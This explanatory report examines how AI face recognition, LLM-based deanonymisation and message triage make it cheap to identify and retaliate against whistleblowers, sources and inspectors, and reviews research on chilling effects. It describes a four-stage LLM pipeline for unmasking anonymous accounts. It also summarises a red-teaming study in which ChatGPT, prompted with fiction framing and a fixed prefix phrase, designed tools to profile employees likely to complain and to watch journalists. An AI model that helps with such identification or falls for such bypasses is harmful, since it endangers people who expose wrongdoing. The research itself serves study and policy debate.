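# AI surveillance and the institutions that hold the powerful to account

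## How powerful actors are held to account, and why identity matters

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to watch people or analyse the records they leave behind, such as camera footage, phone locations, messages and computer log-ins. Police forces, intelligence agencies, employers and shops use it to find suspects, enforce rules and prevent theft. A government or company can use the same tools to find the people who expose its own wrongdoing. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay published on his website in July 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier cites a report that the US Department of Homeland Security uses facial recognition and social-media monitoring to watch journalists, legal observers and protesters.

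Courts, newspapers, regulators and auditors are accountability institutions, meaning bodies or professions that can expose, judge or sanction a powerful actor. They can do little about wrongdoing that nobody is willing to describe. If the people who would speak, sue or investigate expect the powerful actor to find and punish them, some will stay quiet. The institutions then keep their legal powers but have fewer chances to use them.

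### The chain from witness to sanction

Accountability today mostly refers to citizens holding authorities to account, but in 1085 William I of England held his subjects to account by making landholders render a count of what they possessed. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces this history and defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Publishing information does not satisfy the definition by itself, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices can expose waste but cannot stop it, and they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

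This definition starts with the actor having to answer. Wrongdoers try to prevent that, so in practice accountability begins earlier, when someone sees the wrongdoing and someone reports it. A journalist, inspector, auditor or court then verifies or judges the report, and a sanction follows, such as a fine, a conviction or a lost job.

Professional watchdogs start this chain less often than one might expect. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media in 13%, industry regulators in 13%, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, in 7%. The true share for employees may be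 higher, since some may have secretly tipped off the people who got the credit.

Insiders play a larger part in a more recent collection of cases, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. External audits exposed only a few percent. These are frauds against organisations by the people who work for them, so the organisation usually wants the tip. Where the organisation or its leadership is the wrongdoer, whoever receives the tip may want to bury it. That matters because many people first tell someone above them. Among whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or other formal channel, 32% went first to a direct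 supervisor, the most common choice.

### What keeps these people safe

The people at each link have relied for protection on some mix of anonymity, laws that shield them once their names are known, and the high cost of tracking them.

| Link | People it depends on | What has mainly protected them |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Insiders such as employees and contractors; customers | Anonymity, as one of many who could have known |
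| Reporting | Whistleblowers, journalists' sources, complainants, litigants | Anonymity for sources and some whistleblowers; legal protection for litigants, who usually have to give their names |
| Verifying | Reporters, lawyers, inspectors, auditors | Legal protection, such as confidentiality for lawyers and powers of entry for inspectors; the cost of following them |
| Judging and sanctioning | Judges, prosecutors, senior regulators | Legal protection, such as secure tenure; the cost of tracking their private lives |

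Anonymity matters a great deal when people report wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues found that in 45% of the cases employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. In 82% of the cases where employees did give their names, they alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The data cover only people who decided to speak, so they leave out anyone who expected worse and kept silent. A person's retaliation cost is what they expect to lose if the powerful actor learns what they did and punishes them.

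Laws meant to make it easier for employees to expose fraud have had uneven results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect, though their data end only two years later. Financial rewards seem to have worked better. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where such claims are most common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

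Auditors have no anonymity to lose, because the companies they audit hire them. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not.

The expense of surveillance is the protection against it that people notice least. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker police had put on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that following a car covertly for 28 days with a team of five vehicles would cost about $184,800, or $275 an hour. A GPS device would do it for $240, and the cheapest phone company would supply a month of location data for $30, about four cents an hour. At that price, it is worth tracking almost anyone, not just important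 suspects.

Those estimates leave out the labour of going through the data. In 2014 that labour still limited how many people a government or firm could watch, but AI has since made it cheap. Courts can replace this practical limit with a legal one. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* that the US Supreme Court held in June 2026 that a police request for phone location data is a search and generally requires a warrant. However, the Fourth Amendment restrains the state, not a private employer that searches its own records.

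### From data to retaliation

Discussions of surveillance often fail to distinguish between collecting data, identifying a person and acting against that person. Privacy lawyers already distinguish the first two. Seton Hall Law School's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* lists surveillance under information collection and identification under information processing.

Collection produces records, such as badge swipes, camera footage or message logs. Researchers call it dataveillance when software collects records continuously and analyses them automatically. Identification links a face, text, device or record to a named person. It is also deanonymisation if that person acted anonymously or under a pseudonym. Action is what the powerful actor then does to the person, such as dismissing, suing, arresting or smearing them.

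Retaliating against a particular person requires collecting records, identifying the person and acting against them. A company without records has nothing to match a leaked memo against. A company with records but no name can only guess or punish a whole department, which drives away good staff and creates new enemies. A company that knows the name may still be unable to act because the source has retired, lives abroad or has a court order protecting their job. Retaliation can therefore be interrupted at any step. Limits on data storage restrict collection, tools that hide a source hinder identification, and laws against retaliation restrict action.

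The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave an early version of this argument in 1999. According to *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020), she held that what matters is whether others can reach you once they have identified you. The chapter finds this too narrow, since a person who has to keep out of reach is already worse off for being known. Nissenbaum also saw that withholding a name would soon not be enough. In a passage that InterPARES Trust reproduces, she argues that scattered bits of information can together lead to a person, so protecting anonymity means protecting all of that information.

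*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) points out that online companies can recognise a returning user by a persistent identifier and treat that user differently without learning their name. A platform could bury a critic's posts this way, but firing or arresting someone still requires knowing who they are, and those are the punishments whistleblowers and sources mostly fear.

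Even without retaliation, people may refrain from lawful acts because they fear the consequences of being observed. This is called a chilling effect. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) describes the work of the legal scholar Jon Penney, who uses the term for the tendency to censor or restrain oneself in the face of a perceived threat. The threat only has to be believable, so a firm that publicly punishes one employee may silence dozens it never searched for, even if its software works badly, provided the staff think it works well. Researchers have tested how strong this effect is through experiments and records of what people read and write.

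### Three ways to weaken an institution

A powerful actor that can identify the people an institution relies on can deter those who give it information, evade its inspectors, or put pressure on its decision-makers.

Deterrence keeps witnesses, sources and complainants silent, which makes it hard to see from outside. A regulator that receives fewer complaints cannot easily tell whether companies are behaving better or employees are more afraid.

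Evasion works against inspectors and undercover reporters. An unannounced inspection shows how a place normally runs, but with an hour's warning the managers can tidy up. ACFE found that surprise audits were among the four controls associated with the largest reductions in both the size and the duration of frauds. This is a correlation, and well-run organisations may simply be more likely to hold surprise audits, but it fits the idea that surprise helps. A company that recognises an inspector's face or number plate at the gate removes the surprise without hurting anybody.

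Pressure works on judges, prosecutors and senior regulators. Their names are already public, but surveillance reveals more, such as where their children go to school, whom they meet or what they wrote years ago. A powerful actor may threaten them with this information or publish it. Some will hesitate just because they know somebody has looked. Powerful actors can also apply pressure without surveillance, as the auditors who lost their clients show.

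### A case in four links

In an invented example, Ruth is a safety engineer at a company that makes train brakes. While comparing two databases, she finds that someone has altered test results so that a faulty valve passes. About forty colleagues can open the same files.

At this point the company's servers log every file she opens, but nobody has a reason to read the log. Software that flags unusual access could give someone a reason. A manager might then question her before she has told anyone, and the case could end there.

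Ruth reports the alteration to her supervisor, who tells her to leave it alone. She copies the files and sends them, under a pseudonym, to a newspaper reporter. When the reporter asks the company for comment, the company begins leak tracing, searching records and messages to find who passed information to an outsider. The server log lists forty names, but the supervisor remembers a complaint from only one of them, Ruth, and the company dismisses her.

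The reporter already has the files, so finding Ruth does not undo the leak, but it does make the story harder to publish. The newspaper wants a second person to confirm that the figures are false, and the colleague who could do it has just watched Ruth clear her desk. He does not return the reporter's calls. Meanwhile, the rail regulator sends an inspector to the test laboratory without notice. A camera at the gate matches her face to a photograph from an earlier visit, and by the time she reaches the laboratory the technicians have replaced the valve.

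Suppose the evidence holds up all the same. The regulator takes the company to court, and Ruth sues over her dismissal. The judge's name is already public, but the company can still dig through the judge's past and make it known that it has. If the judge is unmoved, the company pays a fine and compensates Ruth. The chain has then worked, but the time it took may discourage the next engineer who finds an altered file from reporting it.

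Much depends on when the company identifies Ruth. If it finds her before she copies the files, the wrongdoing stays hidden. If it finds her after publication, it can punish her and frighten others, but the public already knows about the valve.

The company would not have needed artificial intelligence to find her, either. A list of forty names and a supervisor's memory were enough, and employers were punishing whistleblowers long before anyone could buy a facial recognition system. Cheap identification should matter most when the list has four thousand names, when the matter is too small to justify hiring a private investigator, or when the person sought is a stranger in a crowd. It can also help people who are trying to hold the powerful to account, since a reporter can use the same kind of software to identify people in a video of a crime. Does cheaper identification change who wins often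 enough to bring about power concentration, a lasting shift of control to a few people or organisations that others can no longer check?

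## How AI made identifying people cheap

In 2014, when Bankston and Soltani estimated the cost of following a car, people still had to go through the data that a tracker collected. AI now does much of that work. Face recognition matches a photograph to a named person. Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can link anonymous posts to their author and sort through more messages than any team of analysts could read. How useful these tools are to someone who wants to silence a critic depends on their price, how often they are wrong and how much work they leave for people.

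### Matching a face to a watchlist

A watchlist is a list of people whom an operator wants a system to recognise. The operator supplies a photograph of each person, and software converts it into a template, a string of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the software on large collections of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates. When a camera captures a face, the system makes a template of it, compares that with every template on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. The system reports a name only if the best score passes a threshold the operator has set.

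A low threshold catches more of the people sought, including those who have aged or are looking away from the camera, but it also flags more strangers who resemble them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that companies submit, therefore measures two error rates together. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) defines the false negative rate as the share of searches for a listed person that fail to find that person, and the false positive rate as the share of searches for unlisted people that return a name. An operator can also set the threshold to zero, in which case the system produces a ranked list of candidates and a human investigator chooses among them.

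The best face recognition algorithms make very few errors on good photographs. NIST's largest test searches for police mugshots in a gallery of 12 million people. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the biometrics company Neurotechnology's page about its own results, reports that the best algorithm missed 0.12% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.3%. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.65%. The best systems had reached this level by early 2023, when the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of faces in the mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

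More recent gains have come on harder photographs. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first on the 12-million gallery. It made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs to border-crossing pictures. The American vendor ROC (2025) reported searching 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. Companies choose which results to advertise, but NIST ran the tests.

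A camera above a gate or a crowd gets worse pictures than a police photographer. NIST attributed the low error rates of 2020 to mostly excellent mugshots, which an attendant took of cooperative people. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the system often ranked the right person first, but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. Newer algorithms have probably reduced that share.

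Even a small false positive rate matters when a camera sees many strangers. Suppose 10,000 people pass a gate, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system wrongly flags 0.3% of everyone else. It will flag about 30 strangers and, at best, all ten people sought. In that best case, its recall, the share of the people sought whom it correctly identifies, is 100%, but its precision, the share of its identifications that are correct, is only 25%. A guard could still check those 40 faces by eye in a few minutes. At the same threshold, a list of a few hundred people also produces far fewer false matches than NIST's 12 million, because every extra face on a list is another one a stranger might resemble.

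Face recognition works best for an organisation that already knows whom it wants to keep out. The owner of Madison Square Garden in New York used it to bar lawyers from firms that were suing the company. Governments have used it the same way. According to CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, the Russian authorities use face recognition to stop people who joined past protests from joining new ones.

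### Linking anonymous text to its author

Even without a photo, the text a source writes under a pseudonym contains clues to their identity. Researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can single a person out. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender could identify 87% of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings from Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. But their method needed data arranged in tables. To identify someone from forum posts, a skilled investigator had to read them, and few cases justified the effort.

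Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify the people behind anonymous accounts. They first took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. They removed names, web addresses and account handles, summarised what each user had written, and gave the summary to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and act on what it finds. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest, which is a recall of 67% at 90% precision. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

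The agent was less successful with people who revealed less about themselves. It identified nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for advice on their careers as software engineers. Many of the 36 wrote about general technical topics without mentioning an employer or a project.

The team's most realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody could confirm this with certainty.

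#### The four stages

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study because nobody can see how much the search engine contributed. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a method with four separate stages. They tested it in the opposite direction, starting from 987 named LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An employer with a staff list would also start from names.

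1. Extract. A language model goes through everything an account has posted and writes a short profile of its owner, covering matters such as work, education and interests. It does the same for the LinkedIn page.
2. Search. Software turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then picks the 100 accounts closest to the named person.
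3. Reason. A cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100, or none. A stronger model then examines that single pair in detail.
4. Calibrate. The stronger model attaches a confidence score to the match, and the researchers accept only matches above a cut-off. A higher cut-off means fewer mistakes but also fewer people found, so it raises precision and lowers recall.

With the cut-off set for 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the 987 people, or about 445, with four or five mistakes. The older Netflix method, adapted to the same data, found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the Reason stage, since searching by embeddings alone found only 4.4%.

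At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues projected that it would still be about 27% with 100 million accounts, but that is a guess, since the pool would be more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

#### Why the figures flatter the method

People who link to their LinkedIn page from a forum are not trying to hide. Even with the names removed, their posts probably reveal more about their jobs and lives than a whistleblower's would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they needed people whose identity they could check, and such people are easier to identify than most.

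A harder test gave much lower numbers. The team took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, split each person's posts between those in the main film forum and those in five smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets using only the opinions about films. The method matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90% precision. Nearly half had mentioned just one film in both places. Among those who had mentioned ten or more, it matched 48.1% at 90% precision. Someone who has posted under the same pseudonym for years is therefore much easier to identify than someone who opens an account, describes one piece of wrongdoing and never returns.

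In these tests, everyone the researchers looked for was also somewhere in the pool of candidates. A company that searches a forum for its employees' accounts does not have that assurance, because most employees may have no account there. Lermen and colleagues set out how this affects precision:

precision = pR / (pR + pW + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of the people sought who have an account in the pool. R is recall, the share of those people whom the system matches to the right account, and W is the share it matches to the wrong one. F is how often it picks an account for somebody who has none. If R is 45% and W and F are both 0.5%, then precision, the share of matches that are correct, is 99% when everyone sought is in the pool. It falls to 47% when only one in a hundred is.

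The operator can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. In another test, which matched Reddit users' older posts to newer ones, Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, they could still correctly identify about 9% of the people who did, and 90% of the matches they accepted would be right.

Lermen and colleagues also argue that their method should make no more wrong guesses on ordinary profiles than on the easy ones. Even if they are right, precision could fall, because the method would make fewer correct guesses. If the Hacker News agent had correctly identified 34 people instead of 226 and still made 25 mistakes, its precision would have been 58%.

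These results come from models released up to the end of 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On the film test, letting that model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 1.4% to 2.8%, so stronger models will probably do better on the same posts. According to Lermen and colleagues, the models rely on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice. AI has made it cheaper to look for those clues.

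### What a search of 10,000 people would cost

Running the agent on 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, at $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues write that a human investigator could need hours for each account, but they don't give an exact number. The table assumes three hours at $50 an hour. It also assumes that the agent would be right and wrong at the same rates as on Hacker News, which would give about 6,700 correct names and 740 wrong ones.

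| Task | Assumption | Cost for 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent searches for every author | $1 to $4 each | $10,000 to $40,000 |
| Investigators search for every author | 3 hours each at $50 an hour | $1.5 million, or 15 people working for a year |
| Investigators check the roughly 7,400 names the agent gives | 1 hour each at $50 an hour | About $370,000 |

On these assumptions, the agent is 37 to 150 times cheaper than the investigators. The hourly rate and the three hours are guesses, but halving both would still leave the agent at least nine times cheaper. Checking the agent's names by hand would cost far more than producing them.

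The saving shrinks when people are careful. If the agent could identify only 3% of a more careful group, the same search would produce 300 names at $33 to $133 each, still less than the $150 that a single three-hour attempt by an investigator would cost.

These sums matter most to those who want to identify all their critics. A company that suspects one particular account could already afford three hours of an investigator's time, or even three hundred. But identifying everyone who complained about the company on a forum would have cost as much as a large lawsuit, and now costs less than one employee's yearly salary.

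### Sorting messages nobody had time to read

Intelligence agencies were limited by human attention long before language models existed. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, gives the example of the US National Security Agency, whose mass data collection Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. When Congress asked for results, the agency could point to little more than one $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. It had gathered far more data than it could analyse. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, describes AI as an important solution to this bottleneck.

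One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 3,300 hours to read a million 50-word messages. Agencies and companies used to filter messages by keyword, but a search for "valve" returns every message about valves and misses the engineer who writes only that the test results look odd. A language model can follow an instruction in ordinary language, such as "find people who seem worried about safety". It labels or summarises each message and can pick out the people mentioned, and an analyst reads only the few messages that the model ranks highest. An employer can use the same method to trace leaks.

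Oversight bodies have provided official evidence that agencies work this way. In *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026) (roughly, "AI use is growing, control lags behind"), the Dutch intelligence watchdog CTIVD reported on an investigation it carried out in 2025 and 2026. It concluded that the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services increasingly use AI and automated analysis to structure, filter and analyse data and to find connections between sources. It also found that neither service had a central overview of its systems. According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch watchdog warns intelligence services AIVD and MIVD* (2026), the uses range from analysing vast datasets to summarising texts and mapping networks.

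New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security gave a more reassuring account in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026). Horsley reported that the country's two intelligence agencies use AI for tasks such as triaging large or unstructured data, which human analysts then examine, and that neither agency relied on AI outputs to make decisions. Horsley had access to classified material but left operational details out of the public summary. Neither that summary nor CTIVD's notice describes the use of AI against a whistleblower or a journalist's source, but such a case would be unlikely to appear in a public document.

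Outsiders have to infer more about how Britain's intelligence agencies use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, draws on leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements. It concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and that the software can likely map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The public statements confirm some uses, since the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 wrote in 2024 that they used AI to summarise and to find key information in a "sea of data". They do not show whom the agencies are looking for. Privacy International also found that British law exempts the agencies from many of the rules that apply to other public bodies.

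The evidence is firmer for one attempt to use a chatbot against protesters. In February 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned accounts that it attributed to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations and was meant to report its findings to the Chinese authorities.

### What ChatGPT will help with

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested how readily the chatbot helps with surveillance. Between March and May 2026 they put 110 surveillance requests to the free public version of ChatGPT, each in a new session without logging in. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, profiling individuals and writing monitoring software. Half were plain requests, and the rest used tricks that earlier researchers had found to get round a chatbot's safeguards, such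 as presenting the request as fiction.

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60%. When Hussain and Vincent repeated the 22 failed requests with a short fixed phrase in front, eight more succeeded. ChatGPT also helped with 40 of the 55 requests that used tricks. Overall, it helped with 73 of the 110 requests on the first attempt, or 66.4%.

Some of the answers concerned people who report wrongdoing. One plain request asked for the design of a product that would secretly profile employees, and the answer included a way to estimate how likely each employee was to file a formal complaint. Another asked for a system to watch journalists and activists, and ChatGPT described one that would produce a daily briefing with recommended follow-up actions for each person it flagged. ChatGPT answered 11 of 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, its highest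 rate, and 8 of 18 requests for disinformation and censorship, its lowest.

The percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance requests in general. Hussain and Vincent developed the prompts by trial and error to draw out a wide range of answers, and a different set would have given a different rate. One person judged whether each answer counted as help, though two AI models agreed with those judgments 84.5% to 95.5% of the time. Hussain and Vincent did not compare the answers with what a web search would turn up, and they say much of the information is probably already available in manuals and forums. The study examined only the text of the answers, so it does not show whether a beginner could use them to build a working system. A skilled surveillance engineer would gain little, but a small company or a poorly equipped police force might gain more, because the chatbot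 gathers scattered information in one place and answers follow-up questions.

### Which costs remain

AI can analyse only the records it has. Lermen and colleagues worked with public posts, and their method would find nothing on a source who meets a reporter in person and writes nothing online. A state can buy some records, such as location data from advertisers. To get at private messages, it usually has to obtain a warrant, get help from a company or plant spyware on a phone, and using AI does not change that. Horsley explains that in New Zealand, an agency that wants to use AI in covert surveillance of a private place needs a warrant for the intrusion itself.

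But lawmakers can lower this barrier. A Dutch bill would let the intelligence services run AI over a bulk dataset before anyone has decided whether their staff may look at it (DutchNews, 2026). Bert Hubert, a former intelligence officer and former supervisor of the services, told DutchNews that he had never seen the supervisors so critical. The barrier is often already low for employers, because staff write their messages on the employer's systems.

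Someone also has to check the results, and AI has made checking a larger share of the total cost. If a system names 7,400 people in a day, confirming every name takes months. Checkers need evidence that the software may not have, such as a second document or a confession. An actor that does not mind punishing the wrong person can save money by skipping this step, but its false accusations may end up in court.

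Punishing people mostly takes as much work as it did before AI. A manager has to dismiss the employee and may then face a claim for unfair dismissal. An arrest takes officers and a cell, and a lawsuit takes lawyers and months. The exceptions are punishments that only require refusing someone something, such as entry to a building or a country. Privacy International notes that in early 2025 the US government reportedly used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts under a programme known as "Catch and Revoke", with the students' visas at stake. Withdrawing a visa takes little more than an official's decision. A company that has learned the names of 6,700 critics cannot dismiss those who do not work for it, and it could not afford to sue them all. It would have to sue a few and rely on the rest hearing about it.

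## How being watched changes what people say

A company that sues a few critics to frighten the rest depends on how the rest react. Legal scholars have mostly assumed that people in this position weigh the risks. Penney, in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), traces that assumption to Frederick Schauer, who argued in 1978 that people give up lawful speech because they fear punishment. Schauer called his theory "at bottom, just a branch of decision theory". In its simplest form, a person speaks only if

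benefit of speaking > chance of being identified × retaliation cost

The benefit includes anything the person gains by speaking, from a financial reward to the relief of having stopped a fraud. Suppose an employee values speaking at 10 and would lose 100 if her employer identified and punished her. She speaks as long as the chance of identification is below 10%. If cheap software raises that chance to 30%, her expected loss is 30, and she stays silent unless the loss from retaliation falls below about 33 or a reward raises the benefit above 30. A law that halved the loss from retaliation to 50 would not be enough.

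The software can have this effect even if it is no better than a human investigator. Suppose an investigator finds the source 60% of the time, but costs so much that the employer hires one in only 5% of cases. The chance of identification is 3%. If software with the same success rate is cheap enough that the employer uses it in half of all cases, the chance is 30%.

Mistakes have the opposite effect. If the employer also punishes people who said nothing, silence is no longer safe, and the employee's decision depends on how much speaking adds to her risk. When the employer punishes 30% of those who speak and 25% of those who don't, speaking adds only five percentage points, an expected loss of 5, so she speaks. This holds only if she knows how often the employer makes these mistakes, because she acts on the risk she believes she faces.

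Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a fuller model in which people also choose how strongly to criticise. An authority notices a criticism with probability v + (1 − v) × a, where v is the level of surveillance and a is the strength of the criticism, both between 0 and 1. When v is 0.1, the authority notices 28% of mild criticisms (a = 0.2) and 82% of harsh ones (a = 0.8). When v rises to 0.5, it notices 60% and 90%. Extra surveillance therefore matters most to mild critics, whom the authority had mostly overlooked.

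In the same model, an authority that tolerates no dissent, sees everything and threatens a severe enough penalty silences everyone without punishing anybody. The absence of known reprisals in a company or country may therefore mean that people are free to speak or that they are too afraid to.

### Fear or conformity

Penney thinks fear of punishment explains too little. Americans broke no law by reading about terrorism on Wikipedia, yet he found that people read such articles less after learning about government surveillance. The legal scholar Daniel Solove had already widened Schauer's theory to include other fears, such as being put on a watchlist or having embarrassing information leak. Penney goes further, arguing that when people are unsure whether their conduct is legal, or whether someone is watching, they do what they believe others would do. Surveillance adds to that uncertainty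 and reminds them that others may judge them. They then conform even without a threat of punishment, and they may say more of what others expect as well as less of what they think.

In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was still but appeared to move, and people tested alone gave widely different answers. In groups of three their answers converged, and they kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone.

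Penney also cites experiments in which people behave better beside a picture of eyes, although they know nobody is watching. This evidence is weaker. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that such pictures do not make people more generous. Penney points to later work that did find effects, including on antisocial behaviour such as lying. But most people already accept that they shouldn't lie, and a picture that reminds them of this may not make them withhold a complaint they believe is justified.

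Penney accepts that fear of punishment still matters when surveillance or enforcement targets particular people. The two explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one condition at a time.

| Change | If people fear punishment | If people conform |
|---|---|---|
| A law lowers the retaliation cost, while surveillance stays the same | More people speak | Little changes |
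| Employees learn that most of their colleagues are critical too | Little changes, unless numbers make punishment less likely | More people criticise |
| The watcher has no power to punish | People speak freely | People still hold back |

In March 2014, Penney surveyed 1,212 American internet users about how they would react to several hypothetical situations (*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, 2017). 78% said they would be more careful about what they said online if they knew the government was monitoring them, and 61% said the same about monitoring by an internet company. A company usually has less power to punish its users than a government does, so the gap suggests that fear plays a part. The 61% could reflect conformity, or a fear of what companies do with data.

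In the same survey, 75% of respondents said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics after personally receiving a legal threat, compared with 62% for government surveillance and 39% for a vague new law against cyberbullying. Penney later turned this ranking into a "chilling effects curve", on which the effect grows as the measure becomes more personal, and he counts it as support for his theory. But fear of punishment would produce the same ranking, since the sender of a personal threat already knows whom to punish.

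A Facebook experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), which Penney describes, is better evidence for conformity. Stoycheff reminded some participants that others could monitor their online activity, and those who thought their political opinions were outside the mainstream became less willing to express them. The experiment is still not conclusive, because people with unpopular opinions may also expect harsher treatment.

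Laws against retaliation make speaking up less risky, so they should help people who keep quiet out of fear, but they would do little for someone who keeps quiet because nobody else is complaining.

### An experiment with 827 Swiss internet users

People are often wrong about how they would behave in a hypothetical situation. Rather than asking hypothetical questions, Festic, Büchi and colleagues ran an experiment in September and October 2023, reported in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). They recruited 1,026 people representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and analysed the 827 who responded to at least 12 of 19 prompts.

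The prompts came every three days for six weeks, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of being randomly assigned a version that mentioned dataveillance. Otherwise they saw a version on the same topic that didn't. For example, one article covered new abortion bans in US states, while the dataveillance version described women who were deleting period-tracking apps because they feared the data could be used against them under such a ban. Participants thought the study was about how people read news online. Nearly everyone saw both kinds of article at different times, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves.

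After each article, participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online. The researchers also asked whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it and, if so, asked them to paste in a link to what they found. For some topics, the researchers also asked participants a personal question, such as whether they had had a Covid vaccination, which they could decline to answer because it made them uncomfortable.

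After the dataveillance version, comfort with sharing an opinion was 0.17 points lower on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). The odds that a person would search were 0.87 times as high, and the odds that they would disclose personal information were 0.77 times as high. If someone had a 50% chance of doing each, those chances would fall to about 47% for searching and 44% for disclosing.

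These effects were small and varied between people. Going by the estimated spread, perhaps one person in six became more comfortable sharing opinions after reading about dataveillance. Festic and colleagues suggest that some people react to a threat to their freedom by asserting that freedom. Women, older people and those with less education were already less comfortable sharing opinions, but the researchers found no evidence that surveillance affected them more.

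#### Do the effects add up?

Festic and colleagues found that people who saw more reminders of surveillance were less comfortable overall with searching, but found no such link for sharing opinions or disclosing information. They conclude that people mostly react to reminders in the moment, with little lasting effect.

That conclusion may be too strong. Each participant had a 70% chance of seeing the dataveillance version at each prompt, so most would have seen it between 11 and 15 times, which leaves little variation to compare. For opinions, the estimated effect of going from no exposure to constant exposure was a fall of 0.42 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of more than 0.9 to a slight rise. The data are therefore compatible with either no lasting effect or a considerable one. Six weeks is also short compared with years of working under surveillance.

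#### What does stated comfort show?

People who say they would feel uncomfortable posting an opinion may still post it. Penney describes research on a "privacy paradox", in which people who say they care about privacy give it away for small rewards. The 0.17-point drop is therefore weak evidence about what people post. The other two measures are closer to actual behavior, because participants had to find a link or answer a personal question. On these measures too, participants held back slightly more after reading about dataveillance, although their only audience was a university.

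Participants' trust in the university may have made the effect smaller. In later focus groups with 33 participants, some said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university. However, people do not always judge their own behaviour well, and the participants had already seen their individual results.

It is also unclear why participants held back. The dataveillance versions barely changed how closely watched people felt. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 after those versions and 3.69 after the ordinary ones. The feeling did not rise at all for two of the 19 topics, which the researchers excluded. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by more than the feeling of being watched rose. The articles may have made people hold back by telling them about a specific danger, such as the use of health data to enforce an abortion ban. If so, the experiment was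 more a test of fear than of conformity.

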